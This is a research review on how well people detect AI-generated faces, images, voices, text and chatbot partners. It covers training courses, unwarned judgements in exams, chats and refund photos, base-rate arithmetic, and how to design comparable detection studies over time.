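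*Researchers help people detect AI faces* (University of Southampton, 2026) describes DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute course that explicitly teaches people which clues to use. The first part corrects clues that people take to mean the opposite of what they do, such as good proportions and familiarity. The second introduces clues they overlook, such as a highly polished picture, and in the third, they learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which do not help. According to the university's plan for the course, learners guess whether each face is generated and then see the answer, with one clue per block of faces.

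*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, by Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham, reports four experiments that tested a training course on 661 people. All the generated faces came from StyleGAN2. People did worse than chance without the course and better than chance after it, and this held when the comparison group did an unrelated task instead. Trained people caught more of the generated faces and mistook fewer real faces for generated ones, so they must have become better at telling the two apart. Computer models trained on the same clues reached 94%, well above the trained people, so the faces contained more evidence than people had learned to use.

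### Thirty minutes with intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts, who judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online presentation and then judged another 40. The generated images came from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion and showed people alone or in groups, not just faces. In the presentation, an expert used 50 generated images to explain the five kinds of fault the laboratory had identified in its earlier web experiment. The expert also used seven real images to show that compression or poor focus can cause odd details too.

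Professional experience gave the analysts no clear advantage. Before the presentation, they were right about 72% of the time, while members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the images came. Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly through a gain of 14.2 points on real images, but the figures in their results imply a smaller gain, mainly on generated images.

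The problem is how Kamali and colleagues compared the two halves of the test. One group of analysts saw image set A before the presentation and set B after it, and the other group saw the sets in the opposite order. If A is easier than B, the first group's improvement is the effect of training minus the difference in difficulty, and the second group's is the effect of training plus that difference. Averaging the two improvements therefore gives the effect of training, but Kamali and colleagues used the gap between them. Both groups had the same training, so that gap mainly measures how much easier one set was.

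| | A, then B | B, then A | Average gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% to 73% | 68% to 78% | 5.5 points | 9 points |
| Real images | 67% to 63% | 61% to 71% | 3 points | 14 points |
| Generated images | 78% to 84% | 77% to 87% | 8 points | 4 points |

For portraits, the same method produces a gain of 39.8 points from a starting accuracy of 69.3%, which would take analysts past 100%.

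The paper's signal detection analysis avoids this error by averaging across the two groups. d' rose by a statistically significant 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the small shift towards answering "AI-generated" was not significant. So the analysts became better at telling the images apart, without the loss on real images that Chen and colleagues had found. But every analyst attended the presentation, so the experiment cannot separate the presentation's effect from that of practice on the first 40 images.

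### Learning from feedback

People may improve without a course if they see the right answer after each attempt. In Müller and Choong's 2026 listening game, players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after fifteen. Players could stop whenever they liked, so the later figure covers only those who kept playing, and they may have been better from the start. Both figures are overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gain came from telling real and fake audio apart better (sensitivity) and how much from a change in how readily players called a clip fake (the criterion).

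Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge videos, then judge the same ones again under a procedure that included corrective feedback. On 40 videos from the FakeAVCeleb collection, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. People missed fewer fakes and mislabeled about as many real videos as before, so they got better at telling fake from real on those videos. The gain was small given that people could have remembered individual answers, and for the same reason it may not mean they had learned anything about deepfakes in general.

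### Readers who often use chatbots

With text, experience seems to help far more than short lessons. When Clark and colleagues trained readers in 2021, the best lesson raised accuracy on GPT-3's writing only from 50% to 55%. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by humans or generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, and to explain each judgment in a paragraph. Five readers who often used language models for writing received no training or feedback, but their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

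A group's vote is more accurate than a typical member's. If the five readers had made independent mistakes, each could have been wrong about 7% of the time and the vote would still have failed on only one article in 300. But an individual accuracy of 93% is still far above the scores in most experiments on text, and too high to come from suspicion alone.

These readers relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed more complex features of the writing. They did well even when Russell and colleagues used paraphrasing and other methods to disguise generated articles. Regular use of chatbots probably taught them what to look for, though people who are good at noticing style might also be more likely to use chatbots for writing.

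Familiarity with AI tools had a different effect on the intelligence analysts. Before training, those who used such tools daily mistook 18.5% of real images for generated ones, while those who rarely used them mistook 40.5%. Yet the daily users were only four percentage points more accurate overall, so they probably missed more of the generated images. The difference may not hold up, since each group had about ten people, but it looks more like a greater tendency to call images real than a much better ability to tell real images from generated ones.

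All three models in the articles test date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Readers who use chatbots constantly may learn the patterns in a new model's writing through use, an advantage that people who took a single course on StyleGAN faces don't have. Russell and colleagues' result applies only to the models they tested, so it is still unclear whether these readers learn new patterns quickly enough to keep up.

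### Other generators and later tests

The analysts' d' rose by 0.36, which is close to the drop of about 0.45 that Epoch AI's figures imply between early Midjourney images and those from models released since 2025. A half-hour course could therefore offset much of a few years' progress in generators, but only if people can apply what they learned to the newer images. None of the studies of the four main courses tested whether they can.

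| Course | Generators used | Comparison without the course | Other generators tested | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | Separate untrained groups | No | No |
| Dawel and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | People who took the test twice | No | No |
| DISCERN-AI | StyleGAN2 | Groups that did another task | No | After 20 days |
| Kamali and colleagues | Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion | None | No | No |

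Training people to spot flaws stops working when the flaws disappear. Gray and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on passport photos that blend two people's faces. Training helped when the photos still had blurred hair and jawlines, but it did not help when the experimenters had removed such flaws and taught subtler signs.

Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will remain useful for longer, because the way generators learn may pull faces towards the average. Ivory and colleagues found the opposite pattern with faces from a diffusion model, which participants rated as more distinctive than real ones. Someone who had learned from StyleGAN3 that a forgettable face is probably generated would have been misled. The two sets of faces also differed in other ways, including ethnicity, so the generator may not be the only reason for the reversal. In Australian National University's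 *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the next step is to test other generators.

The courses give conflicting advice about skin. DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore smoothness, while Kamali and colleagues' presentation lists waxy or plastic textures as a sign of AI. Each may be right for its own generators. Texture was the only visual cue associated with higher accuracy in Kim and colleagues' portrait test, which used ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. A person trained on StyleGAN2 images might therefore have learned to ignore a useful clue in newer portraits.

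DISCERN-AI is also the only one of the four with evidence that its benefits last. In two of the experiments, participants took a shortened version and were still above chance 20 days later. The benefits of general advice can fade sooner. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but not permanently. Dawel and colleagues do not yet know how long the effects of their own training last, or whether it works for older adults, who did worst in the portrait test.

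## Judgements made without warning in everyday settings

People taking a detection course or test know that some of the items are fake, but people reading a message, marking an essay or handling a refund are usually thinking about something else and have not been told to look for AI. Whether they catch a fake depends partly on whether they become suspicious. In one experiment covered in the review by Somoray and colleagues, no unwarned viewer mentioned manipulated video.

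### Chat partners

The clearest contrast between warned and unwarned people in Ramos's review comes from a study of typed conversation, which Ramos credits to Kober and colleagues (*Computers in Human Behavior*, 2026). The participants were 21 women, and their partner was either an AI or a human experimenter. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know.

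The sample is so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even if all 21 women contributed to both figures, the 95% intervals would run from about 65% to 95% with a warning and from 32% to 71% without one. A warning probably helps, since someone who suspects a chatbot can ask test questions. But the interrogators in the Turing tests by Jones and Bergen had the same warning and still usually mistook GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human. They chose correctly 79% of the time against GPT-4o without a persona, close to Kober's 85%. A warning may therefore help less when someone has prompted the chatbot carefully.

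In a much larger experiment, no participants were warned about AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into three-member teams that discussed a task by text for ten minutes. The teams ranked survival equipment, debated a dilemma about self-driving cars or invented a film plot. Participants expected to work with other participants, but many teams included one or two AI agents. The agents had ordinary first names, posted at irregular intervals and followed instructions to write casually and make occasional mistakes. The researchers waited until after the discussion to ask whether each teammate was human or AI.

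| | Called AI | Called human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 685 judgements of AI teammates | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| 887 judgements of human teammates | 28% | 56% | 17% |

These answers give a d' of 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.26. Even at the top of that interval, an unbiased person would be right only about 55% of the time, so the participants were close to guessing.

Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues had a stronger bias towards answering "human" than Cooke and colleagues found in their survey of several media. The criterion c, which measures this bias, was about 0.5 if "not sure" counts as a failure to say "AI", and about 0.4 if those answers are left out. Yan and colleagues call the bias slight because another measure, β, was 1.07, where 1 means no bias. But β is the exponential of c times d', and d' measures how well participants can tell AI from human. When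 d' is near zero, β stays near 1 even if the bias is strong.

Asking participants whether their teammates were AI also alerted them to the possibility, but only after the chat. They called more than a quarter of their human teammates AI, and many may not have considered the idea until the researchers asked. The experiment therefore measures what people can work out from memory, and they may have suspected AI even less often during the chat itself. Yan and colleagues also conclude that no minority of participants was good at the task, because individual d' values clustered around zero. However, each person judged only two teammates, far too few to identify a skilled participant.

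The conversations did contain evidence of which teammates were AI. In teams with one AI, a program trained on labelled chats identified it 95% of the time. The agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", than people did, and they used a more varied vocabulary and sounded more positive. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but speed did not reliably distinguish AI from people in these mixed teams. The program had an advantage over the participants because it was trained on many examples from the same agents, and they had seen none.

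Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that people felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only when the AI was labelled as human. They did not test detection, though someone who feels close to a partner has little reason to check whether that partner is human.

### Examination answers

Examiners read for quality, and no one asks them afterwards whether a machine wrote each paper. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 papers written by GPT-4 to psychology exams at the University of Reading, using accounts for 33 invented students (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). Real students submitted 1,134 papers to the same five modules, working at home on either short answers or a 1,500-word essay. The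 researchers gave GPT-4 a standard prompt with each question and submitted every answer unedited. The markers, who were academics and trained PhD students, did not know about the experiment.

Markers flagged four of the 63 papers (6%) for any kind of suspected misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two cases. On average, the AI papers earned grades about half a degree class higher than those of real students.

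The markers had no specific warning, but they had reason to be alert. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and their department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good, material from outside the course and references that did not support the claims. Some compared suspicious answers with ChatGPT's own or ran them through detection software, so even the 6% may not reflect unaided judgement alone.

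Whether the markers could tell AI papers from students' own depends on their false alarm rate, the share of student-written papers they flagged, as well as their hit rate of 6%. If the false alarm rate was also 6%, they were guessing, but if it was 1%, their d' was about 0.8, higher than that of the German lecturers who knew they were looking for AI. Scarfe and colleagues could not establish the false alarm rate, because they had no way of knowing which real students had used AI.

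Flagging a paper also amounts to accusing a student, so a marker who has doubts but no proof may let it pass. This caution can produce a very low hit rate even in people who have some ability to spot generated text, especially when few items are generated. Only about 5% of these papers came from the experiment.

The university's second check was unlikely to catch what the first had missed. Moderators read a random sample of papers, plus any that had failed or that the first marker had flagged. An unflagged AI-written paper with a good grade therefore reached a second reader only if it fell in the random sample.

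The 6% result dates from the first summer after ChatGPT's release. It is a poor estimate for today because markers have since had three years to learn how chatbots write, and students have had as long to learn how to disguise chatbot text.

### Photographs of damaged goods

Merchants, insurers and website moderators decide every day whether to believe a photograph of a cracked screen or a spoiled meal. *Can You Trust What You See?* (June 2026) tested 136 adults without forensic training on this task, asking each to judge ten real and ten generated pictures. The researchers collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. GPT-4o described each one, and six generators made new pictures from the descriptions.

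When participants gave a definite answer, they were right 64.8% of the time. They correctly identified 65.4% of the generated pictures and mistook 35.8% of the real ones for AI, which gives a d' of about 0.76. Detection varied greatly across the six generators. The d' values below use the same false alarm rate for all of them.

| Generator | Hit rate | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 1.84 |
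| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 1.32 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 0.43 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 0.33 |

The paper calls the results for Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image indistinguishable from chance, but both hit rates are well above the false alarm rate of 35.8%. With roughly 200 judgements per generator, a gap of 13 points is too large to be luck. Participants could still tell Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures from photographs, but an equally able viewer with no bias would score only about 56% on a balanced test.

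The pictures and viewing conditions were fairly similar to those at a real claims desk. The researchers rejected studio shots and kept photographs with poor light, motion blur and clumsy framing. Participants could not zoom in, which is also true on many websites that handle disputes. The test was artificial in other respects. Half the pictures were generated, participants knew that some were, and their answers had no consequences. Participants were not judges or jurors, and they had no case file, testimony or record of who had taken the picture, all of which a court would normally consider.

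These differences do not all affect the score in the same direction. The warning and the large share of fakes probably made people more suspicious than a claims handler would be, but without the missing background they lacked useful evidence. The generated pictures may also have been easier to detect than a determined fraudster's, because the researchers used the first picture from each generator, while a claimant can make twenty and send the best, or alter a photograph of the actual goods.

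Participants did worst with genuine receipts, judging 51.3% of them to be AI-generated. Their comments show that they mistook creases, warped paper and uneven printing, which are normal in a receipt from someone's pocket, for signs of AI generation. In a real dispute, a shop could compare the receipt with its own sales records.

### When few items are generated

A 36% false alarm rate is harmless in an experiment, but a shop with mostly honest customers would reject more than a third of their genuine photographs at that rate. The rarer fakes are, the larger the share of items judged fake that are real.

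Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are generated, and that someone judges them with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. This person flags 70 of the 100 generated items and 270 of the 900 real ones, so only 21% of the flagged items (70 of 340) are generated. In a laboratory test where 500 of the 1,000 items are generated, the same person would flag 350 generated items and 150 real ones, so 70% of the flagged items would be generated.

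The calculation is simpler with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is generated by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 70/30, or 2.33. If the odds start at 1 to 9, they rise to 2.33 to 9, which is again 21%. At those starting odds, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the hit rate is more than nine times the false alarm rate. In Kim and Kim's portrait test, the rates were 84.7% and 14.3%, a ratio of about 6, so about 60% of those participants' flags would be wrong if one portrait in ten were generated.

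In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. In samples from earlier in 2026, it was about 9% for .com addresses, 5% for .org and 1% for .edu and .gov.

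The table applies the same hit rate of 70% and false alarm rate of 30% to several of these shares.

| Items | Share generated | Flagged per 1,000 | Share of flags that are correct | Share of unflagged items that are generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on .edu sites | 1% | 304 | 2% | 0.4% |
| All sampled web pages | 10% | 340 | 21% | 5% |
| Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | 440 | 56% | 19% |
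| Typical laboratory test | 50% | 500 | 70% | 30% |

A reader who suspected a page was AI-generated would be right slightly more than half the time on recent pages, but almost always wrong on a university's website. Accepting a page as human-written is much safer on the university's site, mainly because people wrote nearly all of its pages.

The measured shares are approximate. The program also found signs of AI on about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, attributes this largely to misclassified human writing. The true figure for July 2026 may therefore be nearer 9% than 10%, and much of the 1% on .edu and .gov sites may be error. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random sample. The count also includes pages that a person wrote and AI substantially edited, which most experiments would leave out.

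The share of pages also differs from the share of what people read, because a page with no visitors counts as much as a popular one. Sites that require a login or payment are probably underrepresented. The figures cover only text, so they give no base rate for phone calls or photographs in insurance claims.

The calculation also holds the hit and false alarm rates fixed, but people who expect few fakes may flag fewer items. Groh and colleagues' experiment with political speeches suggests that people do not necessarily make this adjustment on their own.

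### What recorded cases leave out

Fakes have appeared in real disputes. *Can You Trust What You See?* cites a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and imposed a penalty for submitting it. It also cites news reports of customers who allegedly sent altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. The shopping platforms said they could not tell whether AI was used.

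Nobody can calculate a hit rate from such cases, because a fake that succeeds usually leaves no record. If an insurer exposes 20 generated photographs in a year, it may have received 25 or 2,000. The exposed ones are also likely to be clumsier than the rest, or to come from disputes with enough money at stake for someone to investigate. False alarms go uncounted too, since an honest customer may give up after the insurer rejects a genuine photograph.

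Planting fakes, as Scarfe and colleagues did, solves the first problem because the researchers know how many they sent, but it requires an institution willing to deceive its own staff. The Reading experiment needed senior management's approval and money for extra markers, and the researchers used only exams where they could arrange both.

In everyday settings, people can also use evidence that laboratory tests remove. An employee can hang up and call the boss back on a known number, and a shop can ask for the broken item. Either check can expose a fake that looks or sounds perfect, so a score of 50% in a laboratory does not mean half of frauds would succeed. The content of a picture can also be enough to expose it. One participant in the legal-evidence test rejected a convincing image of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve the two together, while all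 four AI models in the study classified it as real.

Context can also help a fraudster. In the Hong Kong bank fraud, the familiar voice may have given the manager a reason not to check.

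## Which study designs allow comparison across years

Two tests of image generators from 2025 gave results about 30 points apart. Das reports that US adults identified images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, while viewers in Kim and Kim's portrait test were right 85% of the time. If the tests had taken place three years apart, the gap would have looked like a large change in people or in generators. Because the generators came from the same period, most of the gap must come from how the researchers set up the tests.

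### Why two tests of 2025 generators disagree

Das reports a hit rate and Kim and Kim report overall accuracy, but this difference explains very little of the gap between their figures, because the hit rate in the portrait test was 84.7%.

A second result near 54% can be compared more closely with Kim and Kim's 85.2%, which is also the share of all judgements that were correct. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran the web experiment on difficult pictures from Midjourney version 7, and 53.8% of visitors' judgements were correct.

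| | Pavão | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Men and women in settings such as an airport or a catwalk | Tightly cropped faces |
| Real photographs | Captioned pictures from the web, filtered for quality | Portraits from Flickr |
| Instructions to the generator | The photograph's original caption | A description that the generator wrote after seeing the photograph |
| Selection | Most realistic of several attempts, picked by hand | None described |
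| Practice | None described | Four pictures, with the answers |
| Viewers | 165, from personal and professional networks and social media | 1,664, from online communities and social media |
| Hit rate | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| False alarm rate | 44.2% | 14.3% |
| d' | 0.19 | 2.1 |

Differences between the two groups of viewers are unlikely to explain the difference in scores. Both groups were volunteers, and Pavão thinks the visitors knew more about AI than most people do, which should have raised their scores. The subject matter should also have made Pavão's test easier, because a scene of a person walking through an airport includes hands, shoes and signs, which a generator can get wrong.

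How pictures are selected probably matters a great deal. Pavão writes that many of the rejected attempts still looked artificial or stylised, so a test with the first attempt at each picture would have been easier. Pavão's sample instructions also include settings that reduce Midjourney's usual artistic polish. These settings reduce the painting-like appearance that viewers in the portrait test most often mentioned as their clue. The practice pictures showed viewers in Kim and Kim's study the finish of each generator. The test used only two generators and one kind of picture, so anything they noticed in practice was useful throughout.

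The two groups also differed by 30 points on the real photographs. Pavão's web pictures may look more artificial than Flickr portraits. But viewers also judge photographs by comparison with the fakes around them, so better fakes could have lowered the score on real photographs too. Listeners, for example, called the same human recordings AI twice as often when they were mixed with voice clones as when they were mixed with invented voices.

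Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the 30-point gap, because the studies differed in all these ways at once. A researcher could find out by testing Pavão's pictures with Kim and Kim's procedure, and Kim and Kim's portraits with Pavão's. When tests are run in different years, the viewers may also have changed, which is harder to correct for.

### Old and new items, old and new observers

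A change in scores between two years can come from the items, the observers or both, which makes it hard to interpret. One example is the listening game first run in 2021 and later repeated by Müller and Choong. The table gives the d' for each combination of clips and listeners.

| | Listeners of 2021 | Listeners of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips used in 2021 | 1.21 | Missing |
| Clips used in 2026 | Impossible | 0.92 |

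Müller and Choong changed both the clips and the listeners, so they have only the two figures on the diagonal. The drop of 0.29 between those figures is the sum of the change from old to new listeners on the old clips (top row) and the change from old to new clips with the new listeners (right-hand column).

Without the top-right figure, the published scores are not enough to work out the size of each step. If listeners in 2026 would also have scored 1.21 on the old clips, people's ability had not changed and the whole drop came from the new clips. If they would have scored 1.5, people had improved by about 0.3 and the new clips lowered their score by about 0.6. If they would have scored 0.92, people had become worse at the task and the new clips were no harder than the old ones.

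Researchers could still test today's listeners on the 2021 clips, because those clips came from a public collection. They cannot know how listeners in 2021 would have done with newer generators, which did not yet exist. They can therefore measure the progress of generators only with today's listeners, who may have learned clues that help more with one set of clips than the other.

A study that tests many generators on one date measures how items differ for present-day viewers. *What you see is not what you get anymore*, in which 104 people classified 50 images, has this design, and so does Das's comparison of early Midjourney images with newer ones if the same people judged both. This design doesn't show what people scored when the older images were new. Das's 71% for early Midjourney comes from people who may have seen thousands of such images by the time they were tested. If viewers in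 2022 would have scored only 60% on them, the hit rate on images that were new at the time of viewing would have fallen by 6 points over the period instead of 17.

Researchers often fill gaps in the data with assumptions. For example, in a passage that PetaPixel quotes, Roca and colleagues argue that their 62% accuracy figure probably overestimates people's present ability, because new generators are more realistic. That follows only if people have not improved enough at spotting fakes to offset the added realism.

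To isolate change in people's ability to detect generated media, a researcher has to show the same items to new people in later years, and hardly anyone has done so. The closest approximation comes from experiments with StyleGAN2 faces. In Nightingale and Farid's 2022 paper, viewers scored 48.2% on these faces, and untrained people in the later experiments behind the DISCERN-AI course still did worse than chance on faces from the same generator. Years of contact with generated pictures do not seem to have helped people with these faces. The comparison is rough, though, because the experiments used different faces and photographs.

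Retesting the same people is a poor substitute for testing new people of the same kind. When Hashmi and colleagues had people judge 40 videos twice, with corrections in between, some of the improvement could have come from memory. They counted corrected errors and new errors separately, since a small net gain can result from many answers changing in both directions. Over several years, people would forget individual videos, but they would also grow older, and those who stayed in the study might be those most interested in the subject.

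### A design that would work

Exam boards compare candidates from different years by reusing some questions. A detection study could do the same by keeping a fixed set of real and generated items, called anchor items, in every round. In each later round, the researcher would randomly assign some participants to the anchor items and the others to new items. Comparing the anchor scores with those from the first round would measure how people's ability to detect generated media had changed. The difference in scores between the two later groups would measure how much harder or easier the new items were than the anchor items.

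Testing old and new items on separate groups is better than mixing them in one session, because seeing the old fakes would affect how suspicious people became of the new ones. The anchor group should see the original items in their original proportions, after the same instructions and practice as the original participants.

Anchors have to stay secret, because otherwise scores may improve only because people have seen the answers. This conflicts with the good practice of publishing data. Pavão has released every picture with its label. For their tests of AI models on the portraits, Kim and colleagues published each model's answers under random codes but withheld the list that links codes to pictures, so that others can check the statistics without receiving an answer key. This came too late to keep these portraits secret, since the website had shown them since August 2025 and an earlier data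 release had revealed which were real.

Anchor items also become outdated. Once generators stop producing the faults of 2026, people may forget how to spot them, and a drop in their scores on the old items would then be weak evidence about their skill with new ones. A researcher can limit this problem by using each round's new items as anchors for the next, but error accumulates with each link between rounds. If the errors are independent and each link has a standard error of 0.1 in d', a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.2.

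The fresh items should come from fixed prompts, with the first output used every time. Otherwise, generators can seem to have improved when the experimenter only made more attempts and chose the best. Pavão defends selection because people who post generated portraits also choose their best attempts. That is a good reason to add a set of selected items, but the selection rule has to stay the same in every round, for instance the best of ten attempts as judged by a panel that follows written instructions. The researcher also needs a fixed rule for choosing generators, such as the most widely used products on a given date, because including one weak product could change the results by a few points between rounds.

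Each round also needs new real items, made at about the same time as the generated ones and on the same subjects. If the photographs date from 2015 and the generated pictures from 2028, viewers can use clothes, phones or image resolution to tell them apart. Xue and colleagues matched their video clips by topic, in 21 pairs of one real and one generated clip. Pavão acknowledges that matching creates a risk, because someone who sees two similar pictures may guess that one is real and the other generated. Xue and colleagues avoided this by never showing anyone both versions of a topic, and Kim and Kim avoided it by never repeating a person's face within the main test. Recent photographs from the web may themselves be generated, so it is safer to commission new ones.

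The participants should represent the same population each time. Kim and colleagues found that average d' in the portrait test was 2.33 for people in their twenties and 0.87 for people in their sixties, so a change in the age mix could easily affect scores more than several years of progress in generators.

Quotas help make a sample representative. Xue and colleagues used them to match the US population by age, gender and race, but their participants had all signed up to an online research service. A sample drawn from postal addresses is more representative. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults from a panel recruited this way by the polling company Ipsos, and weighted the answers to match census figures. The poll asked about AI use and did not test detection, but the same kind of sample would suit a detection test.

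Researchers should also report the hit rate and the false alarm rate for every group, and keep the share of generated items constant, so that a change in suspicion isn't mistaken for a change in skill. If Müller and Choong had played the 2021 clips to some of their new listeners, they could have directly tested their idea that listeners had become more sceptical. A false alarm rate well above 27% on the same real recordings, mixed with the same fakes, would have been strong evidence for it.

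### How many judgements and how many items

Small differences from chance take a surprisingly large amount of data to detect. The standard calculation sets two error rates. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when people are really guessing, and wants an 80% chance of finding one when the true accuracy is p. The number of independent judgements is then

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

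1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two error rates. For a true accuracy of 52%, the numerator is 1.40 and the denominator is 0.02. Their ratio is 70, and its square is 4,900.

Judgements by one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. In Pavão's results, scores from sessions of twenty pictures had a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with about 11 if the judgements had been independent. The variance was therefore about 1.6 times as large, and a researcher would need about 1.6 times as many judgements to get the same precision.

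| True accuracy | Independent judgements needed | With clustering as in Pavão's test | People, at 20 judgements each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 31,000 | 1,550 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,700 | 390 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,240 | 62 |
| 60% | 190 | 310 | 15 |

These figures are for comparing one group with chance. Comparing two years takes more judgements because both scores are uncertain. To detect a fall from 52% to 50%, a researcher needs about 9,800 independent judgements in each year. Larger changes require far fewer, and about 125 independent judgements of each set of images would be enough to detect the fall from 71% to 54% that Das reported. Most existing experiments are big enough to detect a change of that size, so for them comparability is a more serious problem than sample size.

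Adding viewers to a study cannot make up for testing too few items. In Pavão's test, accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%. Some of that range was due to chance, because each picture received only about 39 judgements, but the pictures must also have differed in difficulty, with a standard deviation of roughly 9 points. Another set of pictures made the same way would therefore have a somewhat different average accuracy. With that much variation in difficulty, distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 150 pictures, even with unlimited viewers.

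Treating items as a sample means including this uncertainty in the margin of error. A statistical model can estimate the variation between people and between items together, and from both, how far the average might move with new people and new items. Pavão's standard error of 1 point covers variation between sessions. Adding the variation between pictures raises it to about 1.2 points, which still leaves 53.8% clearly above 50%, despite the paper's title.

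Müller and Choong give their overall accuracy a margin of only 0.5 points for 2026 and 0.7 for 2021. These margins would be correct only if all judgements were independent, but each listener made 20 to 30 of them. The number of speech systems matters even more. The 2021 game had 13, and if their hit rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average would have a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate for speech generators of that period. The narrow margins apply to performance on the particular clips tested, while the claim about a change since 2021 extends beyond those clips.

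Items can also be related to each other. In the portrait test, each photograph had two generated counterparts, so an unusual face could affect three items at once. To check this, Kim and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of faces, keeping all three versions of each together, and recalculated the AI models' scores. The margins changed by only about a point, so the relation between items mattered little in this case.

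### Showing that people are at chance

A score that does not differ significantly from 50% does not prove that people are guessing, as the wide intervals in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues illustrate. To claim that people perform at chance, a researcher needs an equivalence test that rules out every difference from 50% large enough to matter.

Before collecting data, the researcher decides how far accuracy can be from 50% and still count as chance for practical purposes. The range might be 48% to 52%. For an unbiased viewer, 52% corresponds to a d' of only 0.1. The researcher then tests two claims separately, that true accuracy is 48% or lower and that it is 52% or higher, and has to reject both to conclude that accuracy is within the range. With a 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 48% and 52%.

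If people really are guessing, a researcher needs about 5,350 independent judgements for an 80% chance of passing this test, or about 8,400 if the judgements are clustered as they were in Pavão's experiment. If true accuracy is 51%, which is closer to the limit, the number rises to about 15,500 before allowing for clustering. Wider limits make the test easier to pass but the conclusion weaker. With limits of 40% and 60%, a researcher could conclude that people were guessing even if they were right 58% of the time.

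The survey by Cooke and colleagues, with about 97 judgements per person, is one of the few large enough to support such a claim. If its answers clustered as much as those in Pavão's study, the 90% interval around its 51.2% would run from about 50.7% to 51.7%. People were therefore reliably better than chance, but by so little that the difference hardly matters, at least for the items in that survey.

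Average accuracy can be near 50% even when people consistently get some items wrong, as with GPT-3's news articles. A claim about "current generators" therefore requires testing each generator, reporting d' as well as accuracy, and including the variation between items in the margin of error.

### Software as a yardstick

An AI model that never changes could in principle replace the anchor items. If its accuracy were lower on this year's pictures than on last year's, the difference would come from the pictures. Kim and colleagues' August 2026 study gives some idea of how well this might work. It tested 19 vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on the portraits that people had judged. Each model first received the four practice pictures with their labels and then classified 198 portraits one at a time.

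Most of the models, like people, had more difficulty with the ChatGPT-4o portraits. Kim and colleagues conclude from this that difficulty depends largely on the pictures themselves. But the study used only two generators, so a model could match people's ranking by chance, and models trained on similar data may agree with one another for that reason.

The gap between the two sets of portraits also varied far too much from one judge to another to serve as a unit of measurement. It was 8.5 points for people, 27 for Grok 4.3, 15 for GPT-5.5 and less than 5 for Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait in both sets, so its hit rate can't be used to tell which set was harder.

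The choice of model matters even more in comparisons over time. The best of the 14 models that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2026 scored 87.1%, and the best of five released by late July scored 92.8% on the same portraits. A lab that used the best available model in each round would have concluded that the pictures had become easier to classify within a month.

Using the same model every year avoids this, but companies update and withdraw the models they host. When Kim and colleagues repeated identical requests to four models after 15 days, GPT-5.4 changed 11.6% of its answers and Qwen3-VL changed 2.0%. Changing the practice examples had a larger effect, with GPT-5.4's score ranging from 64% to 82%. A model with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3-VL, is a better choice because a laboratory can keep its own copy and always use the same examples. The laboratory would also have to keep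 the test pictures out of later models' training data. Kim and colleagues used public portraits and could not rule out that the models had been trained on them.

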